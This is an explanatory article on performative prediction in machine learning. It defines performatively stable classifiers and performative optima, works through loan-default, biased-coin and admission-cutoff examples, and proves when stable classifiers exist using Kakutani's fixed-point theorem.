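# Performatively stable classifiers: what they are, when they exist, and why they differ from the best classifier on the original data

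## What is a performatively stable classifier?

A performatively stable classifier is a prediction rule that no other rule outperforms on the data that results from its own use. The idea comes from performative prediction, the branch of machine-learning theory that studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of a bank that scores each loan applicant for the risk of default and charges more interest to applicants with high scores. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, so some borrowers default who would have repaid at the ordinary rate. The bank fitted its score to past loans, but using the score changes how new loans turn out.

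*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a second effect that is harder to correct. Applicants who learn how the score works may change their payment patterns to get a better one, which weakens the old link between payment patterns and default.

Suppose, for illustration, that all applicants look alike to the bank and that 10 percent of them default when everyone pays the ordinary interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 0.2 percentage points to the default rate. If the bank predicts 10 percent, 12 percent default. If it corrects the prediction to 12 percent, 12.4 percent default. If it predicts 12.5 percent, 12.5 percent default, so that prediction is performatively stable. The feedback strength, b, is how far the average outcome moves when the prediction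 rises by one unit, so b = 0.2 in this example. A negative b describes a self-negating prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) mentions traffic forecasts, where drivers crowd onto the recommended route and jam it.

Economists and sociologists worried about such predictions long before anyone trained a classifier. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast published with authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a solvent bank that fails when a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. By contrast, Merton remarked, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy",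 which people's reactions make false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under mild conditions a forecast can account for its own effect and still come true. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in earnest only in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework that supplies the main definitions below.

### Loss, risk and the original data

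A classifier takes facts about a case, called its features x, and predicts the outcome y. For the bank, the features might be income, age and number of credit lines, and y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not. The prediction can be a yes or no, or a probability; here it is a probability. The classifier's parameters θ are the numbers that determine how it turns features into a prediction, such as one weight for each feature. Training means choosing θ from a set of permitted values. "The classifier θ" usually means the classifier with those parameters.

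A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for the prediction that θ makes on a case z = (x, y). A common choice is the squared error. When the bank predicts 0.10 for a borrower, the loss is 0.9² = 0.81 if the borrower defaults and 0.1² = 0.01 if the borrower repays. The risk is the average loss over a population of cases. If one borrower in ten defaults, predicting 0.10 for everyone has a risk of 0.09. The bank cannot tell these applicants apart, so it has to give them all the same prediction, and no other prediction has a lower risk.

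The original data, D_0, are the distribution of features and outcomes before any classifier is in use. (Papers also call it the base, baseline or initial distribution.) The original-data risk R_0(θ) is the average loss of θ on D_0, and the original-data optimum is the classifier that makes it smallest:

θ_SL = argmin over θ of R_0(θ)

where "argmin" means the value of θ at which the quantity is lowest. The subscript stands for supervised learning, because this is what ordinary training aims at: it treats the data as fixed and looks for the best fit. In the bank's case θ_SL is the prediction of 10 percent.

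### The data that a classifier produces

Perdomo and colleagues represent the effect of deployment on the data with a distribution map, which assigns to each classifier θ the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that follows when θ is deployed. In the bank's case, deploying a prediction p leads to a default rate of 0.10 + 0.2p. The map is causal because D(θ) is what would happen if the bank adopted θ. The bank will usually not know the map. Old records alone do not reveal it, and the bank can see only the data that follow from classifiers it has deployed.

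The performative risk PR(θ) is the average loss of θ on D(θ), which is the loss that the bank meets after deployment. A second quantity separates the two jobs that θ does in that definition. The decoupled performative risk

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average loss of θ′ on D(θ)

has the classifier that produces the data in first place and the classifier under judgement in second. So PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). The order of the arguments varies between papers; Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, for example, put the classifier under judgement first.

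A classifier θ_PS is performatively stable if

DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ) for every θ,

and a classifier θ_PO is a performative optimum if

DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every θ.

The two lines differ only on the right-hand side, where each alternative θ is evaluated on the data that θ_PS produces for stability, but on the data that θ itself would produce for optimality. Since θ_PS is one of the alternatives that θ_PO must match or beat, PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_PS). In general, neither property implies the other. If deployment has no effect on the data, so that D(θ) = D_0 for every θ, then the stable classifier, the performative optimum and the original-data optimum are the same.

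The bank's performative optimum is a prediction of zero. With that prediction, everyone pays the ordinary interest rate, 10 percent default, and the average squared loss is 0.100. At the stable prediction of 12.5 percent, the average loss is 0.109, even though the stable prediction matches the default rate exactly and the prediction of zero does not. The loss is lower at zero because fewer people default, which leaves less to get wrong.

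Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a useful way to take this apart. Start from the data that some current classifier φ produces. The performative risk of a new classifier θ is then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first term is the loss of θ on present data, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from moving the population to new data, which they call steering. If the bank goes from 12.5 percent to zero, the loss on present data rises from 0.109 to 0.125, but the shift in the data then takes it down to 0.100. The stability condition has no steering term, because the data stay put while the rivals compete. (The loss here counts only errors of prediction. A bank that minds about profit would use another loss, and its optimum would be different too.)

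Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the bank can check stability by collecting data under its current classifier, fitting the best classifier to those data, and seeing whether the new one does any better. To check optimality, it would need to know how every other classifier performs on data that nobody has seen yet. They compare stable classifiers to echo chambers because the data the bank sees never contradict its model, even though another model might have a much lower loss.

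### Stability as a fixed point of retraining

Companies often respond to shifting data by retraining: they deploy a model, fit the best model to the data that result, deploy that one, and so on. The technical name is repeated risk minimisation. Write G(θ) for the classifier with the lowest risk on D(θ), that is, the θ′ that minimises DPR(θ, θ′). Retraining is then the rule

θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t)

with t counting the rounds. Now suppose that the bank deploys a stable classifier. The data become D(θ_PS), and by the definition of stability no classifier has a lower risk on D(θ_PS) than θ_PS has. So the next round of training returns θ_PS again: G(θ_PS) = θ_PS. The argument also runs backwards, since any classifier that comes back unchanged from retraining must have the lowest risk on its own data. Stable classifiers and fixed points of retraining are therefore the same objects. (If several classifiers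 tie for the lowest risk, the stable one is among them, and the bank has no reason to switch.)

In the opening example, retraining starts from the best prediction on the original data, 10 percent, and then produces 12, 12.4, 12.48 and so on, approaching the stable prediction of 12.5. The predictions converge because the feedback is weak. Strong feedback can prevent retraining from ever converging.

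*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable classifiers to Nash equilibria and performative optima to Stackelberg equilibria, two concepts from game theory. With a stable classifier, the decision-maker has picked the best model for the current data, just as each player in a Nash equilibrium has chosen the best reply to the other's current choice. With a performative optimum, the decision-maker has picked a model by anticipating how the data will shift in response, just as the player who commits first in a Stackelberg equilibrium anticipates the other's reply.

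### Three ways to compare the two classifiers

A stable classifier is the best one for D(θ_PS), which may differ greatly from the original data D_0. The definition of stability does not refer to D_0. Any claim that a stable classifier is "worse" or "better" than the original-data optimum therefore needs to specify the data on which they are compared, and three choices are common.

| Comparison | Original-data optimum | Stable classifier |
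|---|---|---|
| Both on the original data | R_0(θ_SL) | R_0(θ_PS) |
| Each on its own training data | R_0(θ_SL) | PR(θ_PS) |
| Both after deployment | PR(θ_SL) | PR(θ_PS) |

θ_SL is defined as the classifier with the lowest risk on the original data, so a performatively stable classifier cannot have lower risk there. The remaining questions are how large the gap in risk is and what causes it.

If the bank evaluates each classifier on its own training data, it gets the losses shown in its training reports, which are 0.090 for the first round and 0.109 for the round at which retraining settled. Each prediction is the best possible for its data, so the whole difference comes from the population, where a default rate of 12.5 percent leaves more uncertainty than a rate of 10 percent. The two losses are therefore easy to misread as a comparison of the classifiers.

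After deployment, θ_SL no longer faces the data distribution it was trained on, while θ_PS still does. This doesn't guarantee that θ_PS performs better, because neither classifier was chosen for low performative risk, which is a classifier's risk on the data its own deployment produces. Which one does better on that measure depends on the distribution map. This is the comparison that matters to a bank choosing between them, since the original data describe what happens when it uses neither.

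### What the framework assumes

The definitions make the strong assumption that the same classifier always induces the same distribution. Perdomo and colleagues state explicitly that D(θ) does not depend on the date or on earlier classifiers. Under this assumption, a bank that switches to a lenient score after ten years of a harsh one must see the same distribution of applicants as a bank that was lenient from the start. This is hard to believe in many settings. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) objects that responses may depend heavily on the history of deployments, and that different groups learn about a new classifier at different speeds, so the data may keep shifting while the classifier stays the same. It instead lets the next distribution depend on both the current distribution and the classifier.

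The definitions also don't specify how long people take to react. D(θ) is the distribution once they have finished. Kehrenberg and colleagues reckon that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route advice, while a bank might wait years for its applicants to adapt and for their loans to end. If the decision-maker retrains faster than people adapt, the roles can switch, so that people lead and the decision-maker follows. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that people in that position do best to choose their behaviour with the next retraining in mind.

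Two further simplifications matter less for the theory. The map takes the exact parameters as its input, although applicants mostly see decisions, not weights. Deployment is also the only thing that changes the data, so D(θ) does not include the effect of a recession that raises defaults under every classifier.

The framework allows a classifier to change the outcomes, the features, or both. In the invented bank example, only the outcomes change. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this outcome performativity and gives the example of a heart disease forecast, which may change a patient's treatment and therefore the chance of disease, but not the patient's age or smoking history.

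Nor do the definitions require the data to respond smoothly, though most theorems do. The usual measure is the sensitivity, ε. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two classifiers θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A small ε means that similar classifiers lead to similar data, and ε = 0 means that the data don't depend on the classifier, as in ordinary supervised learning.

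### Strategic classification as a special case

The applicants who change their payment patterns to improve their score are an example of strategic classification, an older line of work on people who change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision from a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may change his features before the verdict. In the paper's school admissions example, the number of books in the parents' home correlates with success at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Contestant gets +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. He therefore changes his features only if he would otherwise be rejected and can get accepted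 at a cost of less than 2.

This behaviour is enough to define a distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues build D(θ) by drawing a person (x, y) from the original data and replacing x with the features x′ that maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the benefit of showing x′ to the classifier θ and c is the cost of getting from x to x′. The outcome y stays the same. All the definitions so far then apply unchanged.

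For their simulations of credit scoring they choose a benefit that falls in a straight line as the weighted sum of the features rises, since a higher sum means a higher predicted risk, and a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε). Setting the derivative to zero gives

x′ = x − εθ

for the features that people are able to change. Everyone moves by the same amount, and moves furthest on the features with the largest weights. The constant ε sets how cheap it is to change, and it also serves as the sensitivity of the resulting map.

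Keeping y fixed means treating every change of features as gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a review of the field, explains that this is often too harsh. A student who changes schools to get a better class rank has gamed the rule, but a student who studies more has become a better candidate, and her outcome should change with her features. The standard model also leaves out the bank's interest-rate effect, which changes borrowers' outcomes without changing their features.

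In the game of Jury and Contestant, Hardt and colleagues measure Jury's accuracy by comparing its verdict on Contestant's altered features with the true label of the original features. This is accuracy after deployment. They look for the classifier that maximizes it, which is a performative optimum. A bank that merely retrains on each year's applicants will instead arrive at a stable classifier, if it settles at all.

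## How do the stable classifier and the original-data optimum compare in two small examples?

In both examples below, the stable classifier does worse than the original-data optimum on the original data but better after deployment. The first example is a biased coin, where predictions change the outcomes but not the features. The second is an admission cutoff, where people change their features but their outcomes stay the same.

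### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues imagine a coin whose bias depends on a feature and on the prediction itself. The feature X is +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 or 0. Once the classifier θ is in use, the chance that Y = 1 is

1/2 + μX + bθX

while the classifier predicts

1/2 + θX.

The loss is the squared error. The constant μ, between 0 and 1/2, is the strength of the link between X and Y before anyone makes predictions, and b is the feedback strength. θ is how far the prediction differs from even odds. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025) present the coin example as a loan, with Y = 1 if the applicant repays. If μ = 0.2, 70 percent of applicants with X = +1 repay in the original data, and 30 percent of those with X = −1 do.

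All the risks follow from a property of squared error. If an event has probability p and the prediction is q, the average loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is uncertainty that no prediction can remove, and the second is the penalty for missing p.

Now let the bank deploy a classifier φ and judge another classifier θ on the resulting data. Write m = μ + bφ, so that the chance of repayment is 1/2 + mX. Because X² = 1, both groups of applicants have the same average loss:

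DPR(φ, θ) = 1/4 − m² + (m − θ)².

It therefore makes no difference how common each group is.

On the original data there is no feedback, so m = μ and

R_0(θ) = 1/4 − μ² + (θ − μ)².

This is smallest at θ_SL = μ.

On the data that φ produces, the best classifier is θ = m = μ + bφ. The deployed classifier is stable if it is itself the best one, which means θ = μ + bθ, and so

θ_PS = μ/(1 − b).

For the performative optimum, the classifier under judgement also produces the data. Setting φ = θ and multiplying out gives

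PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2b)θ².

The derivative is zero at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2b),

which is a minimum as long as b is below 1/2.

The table gives the results for μ = 0.2, with feedback of equal strength in each direction. For comparison, predicting 1/2 for everyone has a risk of 0.25 in every case.

| Feedback | Classifier | θ | Original-data risk | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | Original-data optimum | 0.200 | 0.2100 | 0.1940 |
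| b = 0.2 | Stable classifier | 0.250 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
| b = 0.2 | Performative optimum | 0.333 | 0.2278 | 0.1833 |
| b = −0.2 | Original-data optimum | 0.200 | 0.2100 | 0.2260 |
| b = −0.2 | Stable classifier | 0.167 | 0.2111 | 0.2222 |
| b = −0.2 | Performative optimum | 0.143 | 0.2133 | 0.2214 |

When b = 0.2, the stable classifier overshoots μ, the optimum on the original data, by 0.05, which raises its risk on that data by 0.05² = 0.0025. Any departure from μ raises the original-data risk by its square, regardless of the feedback's direction.

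After deployment, the stable classifier is more accurate than the original-data optimum, which fit the original data better. For applicants with X = +1, the original-data optimum still predicts a repayment probability of 0.70, but 74 percent of them now repay. The stable classifier predicts 0.75, and 75 percent repay.

The bank's training reports would show the risk falling from 0.2100 to 0.1875, an apparent gain of 0.0225. Most of that gain, 0.0160, would have occurred without retraining, because deploying the original-data optimum made the population easier to predict and lowered that classifier's risk to 0.1940. Replacing it with the stable classifier lowers the risk by only the remaining 0.0065.

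### What the sign of b does

Subtracting the original-data risk from the performative risk leaves a single term:

PR(θ) − R_0(θ) = −2bθ².

This is the steering effect that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate from learning, measured relative to the original data. When b is positive, deployment lowers the risk of every classifier that scores the two groups differently, and lowers it more when the difference is larger. Under the stable classifier, the feedback moves the groups' repayment rates from 70 and 30 percent to 75 and 25 percent, which leaves less uncertainty about each applicant.

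A negative b pulls the two groups' repayment rates together. With b = −0.2, the stable classifier produces rates of about 67 and 33 percent. Its risk is 0.2111 on the original data and 0.2222 on the data it produces itself, both worse than the original-data optimum's training risk of 0.2100. A bank that looked only at these numbers would conclude that retraining had damaged its model and might go back to the old one. Going back would raise the risk in use from 0.2222 to 0.2260.

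Hardt analyses a more general version, in which the average outcome is a fixed signal plus b times the prediction. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video, and the fixed signal might be the video's quality. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them longer and b is positive. The stable prediction is the fixed signal divided by 1 − b.

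In the coin example, where the signal is μX measured from even odds, the stable classifier multiplies the original pattern by 1.25 when b = 0.2 and by 0.83 when b = −0.2. It exaggerates a pattern that the feedback reinforces and understates one that the feedback weakens. Hardt also lets b vary with the features, so a single stable predictor can exaggerate the pattern for some cases and understate it for others.

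The sign of b alone does not determine whether the stable classifier's own data are easier to predict. In the coin example, positive feedback moves both groups away from even odds, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. In the earlier example of a bank that gives every applicant the same prediction, b was also 0.2, but the default rate moved towards even odds, so the training risk rose.

The two examples also differ in which classifier does better after deployment. In the coin example, the performative risk is a parabola with its lowest point at θ_PO, and the stable classifier's distance from that point is 1/(2(1 − b)) times the distance of the original-data optimum. This factor is below 1 whenever b is below 1/2, so the stable classifier does better for every such b except zero. In the example with a single prediction for all applicants, the stable prediction of 12.5 percent does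 worse, with a performative risk of 0.109, against 0.106 for the original-data optimum of 10 percent.

The stable classifier and the original-data optimum can be the same even when predictions affect the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) has an example in which the outcome averages μ whatever the prediction, and a larger prediction only makes the outcome more variable. Under squared loss the best fit to any such data is μ, so the stable prediction is μ, and so is the original-data optimum if the original average is μ too. A smaller prediction would have a lower performative risk because it makes the outcome less variable, but retraining always returns μ. Under squared loss, the stable classifier can do worse on the original data only if the feedback changes the average outcome that the model is fitting.

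### A cutoff that applicants can reach

The classifier in the coin example outputs a probability, while the one in the second example outputs a yes-or-no decision. The second example uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate.

Applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant is qualified if their original score is at least 0.5. The institution accepts everyone whose score is at least t. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.2, but they do so only if it gets them accepted, and doing so doesn't change whether they are qualified. This is a small case of the game between Jury and Contestant from Hardt and colleagues. Contestant gains 2 from being accepted and loses 10 per unit of score added, so the most it is willing to add is 0.2.

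If the institution ignores all this and fits a cutoff to the original data, it picks t = 0.5 and makes no errors on that data. Once it deploys that cutoff, everyone with an original score between 0.3 and 0.5 raises their score to 0.5 and gets in. They are 20 percent of the applicants, and none of them is qualified.

At other cutoffs t, applicants with original scores from t − 0.2 to t also move to t, leaving a cluster at the cutoff and nobody just below it. The institution in effect accepts everyone whose original score is at least t − 0.2. For cutoffs between 0.5 and 0.7, it accepts unqualified people with original scores from t − 0.2 to 0.5, so the performative risk is 0.7 − t. On the original data, the same cutoff rejects qualified people with scores between 0.5 and t, so its error is t − 0.5.

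To see which cutoffs are stable, suppose the institution uses a cutoff t between 0.5 and 0.7 and tests another cutoff c on its current data.

- If c lies in the empty stretch between t − 0.2 and t, it accepts exactly the same people as t does. The error is 0.7 − t, as before.
- If c is below t − 0.2, it accepts those people and some more unqualified ones, so the error goes up.
- If c is above t, it turns away the whole pile, including its qualified members, along with anyone between t and c. The error is c − 0.5, which is always more than t − 0.5 but can come as close to it as the institution likes.

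So the threshold t is stable if 0.7 − t ≤ t − 0.5, that is, if t ≥ 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the people bunched at the threshold have original scores from 0.4 to 0.6. Half of them are qualified, so the institution gains nothing by turning them away.

Cutoffs outside this range are not stable. Below 0.5, everyone in the pile is unqualified, and raising the cutoff to 0.5 removes every error. Above 0.7, some qualified people are too far below the cutoff to reach it, so they keep their original scores. The institution can then see from its data that lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would admit them but no one unqualified. The stable cutoffs are therefore exactly those from 0.6 to 0.7.

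| Cutoff | Stable? | Original-data risk | Performative risk | Qualified applicants who must raise their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (original-data optimum) | No | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.65 | Yes | 15% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.70 (performative optimum) | Yes | 20% | 0% | 40% |

For cutoffs between 0.5 and 0.7, the two risks add up to 20 percent, so raising the cutoff reduces the risk in use by as much as it increases the risk on the original data. At 0.7, the classifier makes no errors in use but misclassifies about a fifth of the original applicants, all of them qualified, with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. It would make those errors in practice if applicants did not react, for instance in the first weeks after a cutoff change that nobody had heard about. Once everyone reacts, the errors disappear because each of those applicants can reach 0.7.

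The cutoff of 0.7 is both stable and performatively optimal. An institution that anticipates the applicants' movement can find it by adding their reach of 0.2 to the original cutoff. In the coin example, by contrast, a stable classifier is optimal only when b = 0.

Retraining may not find that cutoff. Suppose the institution can set the cutoff only in steps of 0.01 and keeps the current one if there is a tie. Starting from 0.50, it sees a cluster of unqualified people at 0.50 and moves the cutoff to 0.51, where a new cluster forms. It keeps raising the cutoff this way until it stops at 0.60, the least accurate of the stable cutoffs.

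The result also depends on how ties are treated. On the data that a cutoff of 0.7 produces, nobody has a score between 0.5 and 0.7, so a cutoff of 0.5 also makes no errors. An institution that always chose the lowest of the tied cutoffs would return to 0.5 and admit the unqualified 20 percent again. If stability required a classifier to make fewer errors than every other classifier, none of these cutoffs would be stable.

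Problems of this kind typically have a range of stable cutoffs. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) study a smoother version in which the chance of being qualified rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at one point. They prove that the institution's equilibrium cutoffs form an interval, and that the top of this interval is the cutoff with the highest accuracy after people respond.

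Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, find an interval of stable cutoffs with the same kind of lower end, where half of the people who moved are qualified. Their interval extends to the highest permitted cutoff because they use a weaker condition, which requires only that no small change in the cutoff reduces the error. A cutoff of 0.8 meets that condition here because nobody's score is just below it, even though lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would remove every error.

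A cutoff of 0.7 gives the institution its lowest error rate, but neither risk column includes the applicants' cost of raising their scores. Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a classifier as the average cost that a qualified person must bear to be accepted, and they show that any gain in accuracy over the original cutoff increases this burden. At 0.7, 40 percent of the qualified applicants have to raise their scores to be accepted, compared with 20 percent at 0.6. Milli and colleagues therefore see an advantage in the lower equilibrium cutoffs, which are less accurate but place a smaller burden on qualified people.

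The example also assumes that applicants know the cutoff and hit it exactly, which is often false. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best rates. The scores show no pile at 620 and no gap below it. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but teachers had caused them by raising pupils' marks just enough to pass, and the jumps disappeared after the grading was reformed. The range of stable cutoffs also vanishes if even a small random share of applicants never change their scores.

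## When does a stable classifier exist?

A stable classifier exists if the permitted parameters form a bounded, convex set that includes its boundary, the loss is convex in the parameters, and the data change continuously with the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues prove this with a fixed-point theorem from topology. Some problems that don't meet these conditions still have stable classifiers, but without any one of the three, a problem can have none.

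### The general theorem

In full, the theorem assumes that

- the set Θ of permitted parameters is compact and convex,
- the loss ℓ(z; θ) is convex in θ and jointly continuous in z and θ, and
- the distribution map D(θ) has some finite sensitivity ε.

It concludes that at least one performatively stable classifier exists.

A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edge, and convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A loss is convex if averaging the parameters of two classifiers, with any weights, gives a classifier whose loss is no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. Joint continuity means that small changes to the case and the parameters together change the loss only a little.

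Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting probabilities, has a convex loss. So if a bank uses it with bounded weights θ, and applicants shift their features from x to x − εθ, a stable classifier exists however easily they can do so. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of ε. The size matters for whether retraining converges, which is a separate question.

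### Kakutani's theorem

A stable classifier is a fixed point of retraining. Several classifiers may tie for the lowest risk on D(θ), so G(θ) now stands for the set of all classifiers that achieve it. Then θ is stable if it belongs to G(θ).

The simplest case has one parameter θ between 0 and 1 and no ties. In a plot of G(θ) against θ, the fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The graph starts on or above the diagonal, because G(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because G(1) is at most 1. If G is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal at least once.

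*Fixed Point Theorems* (Nachbar, 2022) explains why this picture fails with more parameters. With two parameters, the graph lies in four-dimensional space and the diagonal is a plane, which doesn't divide that space in two. Brouwer's theorem shows that every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself still has a fixed point.

Kakutani extended this in 1941 to maps that assign a set to each point. Such a map G has a fixed point if each assigned set is non-empty and convex and the graph of G is closed. The graph is closed if, whenever θₙ approaches θ and points φₙ in G(θₙ) approach φ, φ is in G(θ).

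Two examples from Nachbar show why the sets must be convex. Both assign 1 to every point below 1/2 and 0 to every point above it. The first assigns 1/2 the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the graph crosses the diagonal there and 1/2 is a fixed point. The second assigns 1/2 only the endpoints, 0 and 1, so the graph never meets the diagonal and there is no fixed point.

### The proof

It remains to check that G meets Kakutani's conditions.

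G(θ) is non-empty because DPR(θ, θ′) is a continuous function of θ′, and a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum.

G(θ) is convex because the loss and Θ are both convex. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ both have the lowest risk m on D(θ). Every classifier on the line segment between them is in Θ because Θ is convex. The risk is an average of convex losses, so it is convex too, and each of these classifiers has a risk of at most m. No classifier in Θ has a risk below m, so they are all in G(θ).

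The graph is closed because the data and the loss change continuously. Let θₙ approach θ, and let φₙ in G(θₙ) approach φ. For any rival θ′,

DPR(θₙ, φₙ) ≤ DPR(θₙ, θ′).

By sensitivity, D(θₙ) approaches D(θ). Both sides of the inequality therefore converge to their values at the limit, which gives DPR(θ, φ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′). No classifier has lower risk than φ on D(θ), so φ is in G(θ). By Kakutani's theorem, some θ_PS belongs to G(θ_PS), and this θ_PS is a stable classifier.

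The last step needs a condition that the proposition doesn't state, for instance that all the data lie in a bounded region. Without such a condition, a tiny share of cases can move very far, making the average loss jump even though the earth mover's distance stays small. Suppose that deploying θ between 0 and 1 produces z = 1/θ with probability θ² and z = 0 otherwise, while deploying 0 always produces z = 0. This map has a sensitivity of at most 3, but the average of z² is 1 for every θ above 0 and drops to 0 at θ = 0. If the loss is (z² − 1/2)θ, the best response to any θ above 0 is 0, and the best response to 0 is 1, so no θ is stable.

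### The same argument in 1954

The 1954 proofs that a published forecast can still come true used fixed points in the same way. Morgenstern had described an endless regress, in which people react to every correction the forecaster makes. Simon answered him for election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered him for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out their assumptions in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, publishing a price forecast P changes what suppliers expect, and the price becomes R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that there is a forecast P* with R(P*) = P*, which comes true when it is published.

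The forecaster needs to know R to work out P*, and R depends on how far suppliers believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera objects that a correct forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. This objection limits the theorem's practical use but does not affect the proof. Grunberg and Modigliani themselves separated the question of whether a correct forecast exists from the question of whether a forecaster can find it. When the philosopher Roger Buck read them as saying that a correct forecast is possible if the successive corrections converge, they replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood the theorem.

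Their condition is also weaker than stability once a predictor uses features. Perdomo points out that it only requires the average forecast to equal the average outcome. Suppose the coin example has two equally common groups and the classifier predicts 1/2 for everyone. Half of all applicants then repay, so the forecast is right on average. But one group repays 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, so a classifier that distinguishes the groups fits the same data better.

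Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later showed that even a forecast that only has to be statistically correct may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### When the response jumps

The 1954 theorems and the theorem for classifiers both assume a continuous response. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which the response is discontinuous and no stable classifier exists. The classifier makes a single prediction θ between 0 and 1 and is trained with squared loss. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and always 1 if θ is lower. The best fit to the resulting data is therefore always on the other side of 1/2 from θ, so no prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

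A performative optimum still exists. It is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, since every other prediction is further from the outcome it produces. It isn't stable, because predicting 1/2 produces an outcome of 0, which a prediction of 0 would fit perfectly.

Jumps like this arise when people act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo describe public schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and they cite a jump in graduation rates at such a cutoff in Wisconsin.

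Suppose a group of similar pupils graduates at rate u without help and at a higher rate h with it, and the school helps them if their predicted rate is below τ. A prediction of h is stable if h is below τ, because the pupils then get the help that makes it true. A prediction of u is stable if u is at least τ, because they then get no help. Neither prediction is stable exactly when u is below τ and h is not, which means that the help lifts the group's graduation rate to the cutoff or above it. For example, let u = 0.4, h = 0.6 and τ = 0.5. If the prediction is 0.4, the school helps the pupils and 60% graduate, but if it is 0.6, the school doesn't help them and only 40% do. The same happens in medicine if doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above some threshold and the treatment brings their risk below it.

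When the prediction is a single number, a jump can prevent a stable prediction from existing only if it is self-negating, meaning that a higher prediction lowers the outcome. Nachbar notes that a function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point if it never decreases, however many jumps it has. If we reverse the alternating example, so that the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, both 0 and 1 are stable. Predictions used to help people at risk are usually meant to be self-negating, since the help is intended to lower the risk that was predicted.

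A stable classifier exists again if the response to predictions is gradual. Suppose θ in the alternating example is a predicted dropout risk, pupils drop out without help, and help always works. Suppose also that the chance of getting help rises evenly from 0 at a predicted risk of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55. Predicting 0.5 is now stable. Retraining still won't reach it starting from 0.2, because the prediction goes to 1, then 0, then 1 again.

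A varied population can also smooth the response. If pupils' scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few pupils across the cutoff, so D(θ) may change continuously even though each pupil's treatment jumps. This can fail when many pupils have nearly the same score. Another option is to deploy several classifiers at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that approximately stable mixtures exist under convex losses.

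### When the parameters have no bound

Suppose the prediction θ can be any number and the average outcome is s + θ, where s > 0. The feedback strength is then b = 1. Under squared loss, the best fit to the resulting data is s + θ, so each retraining raises the prediction by s and there is no fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues use this example with s = 1.

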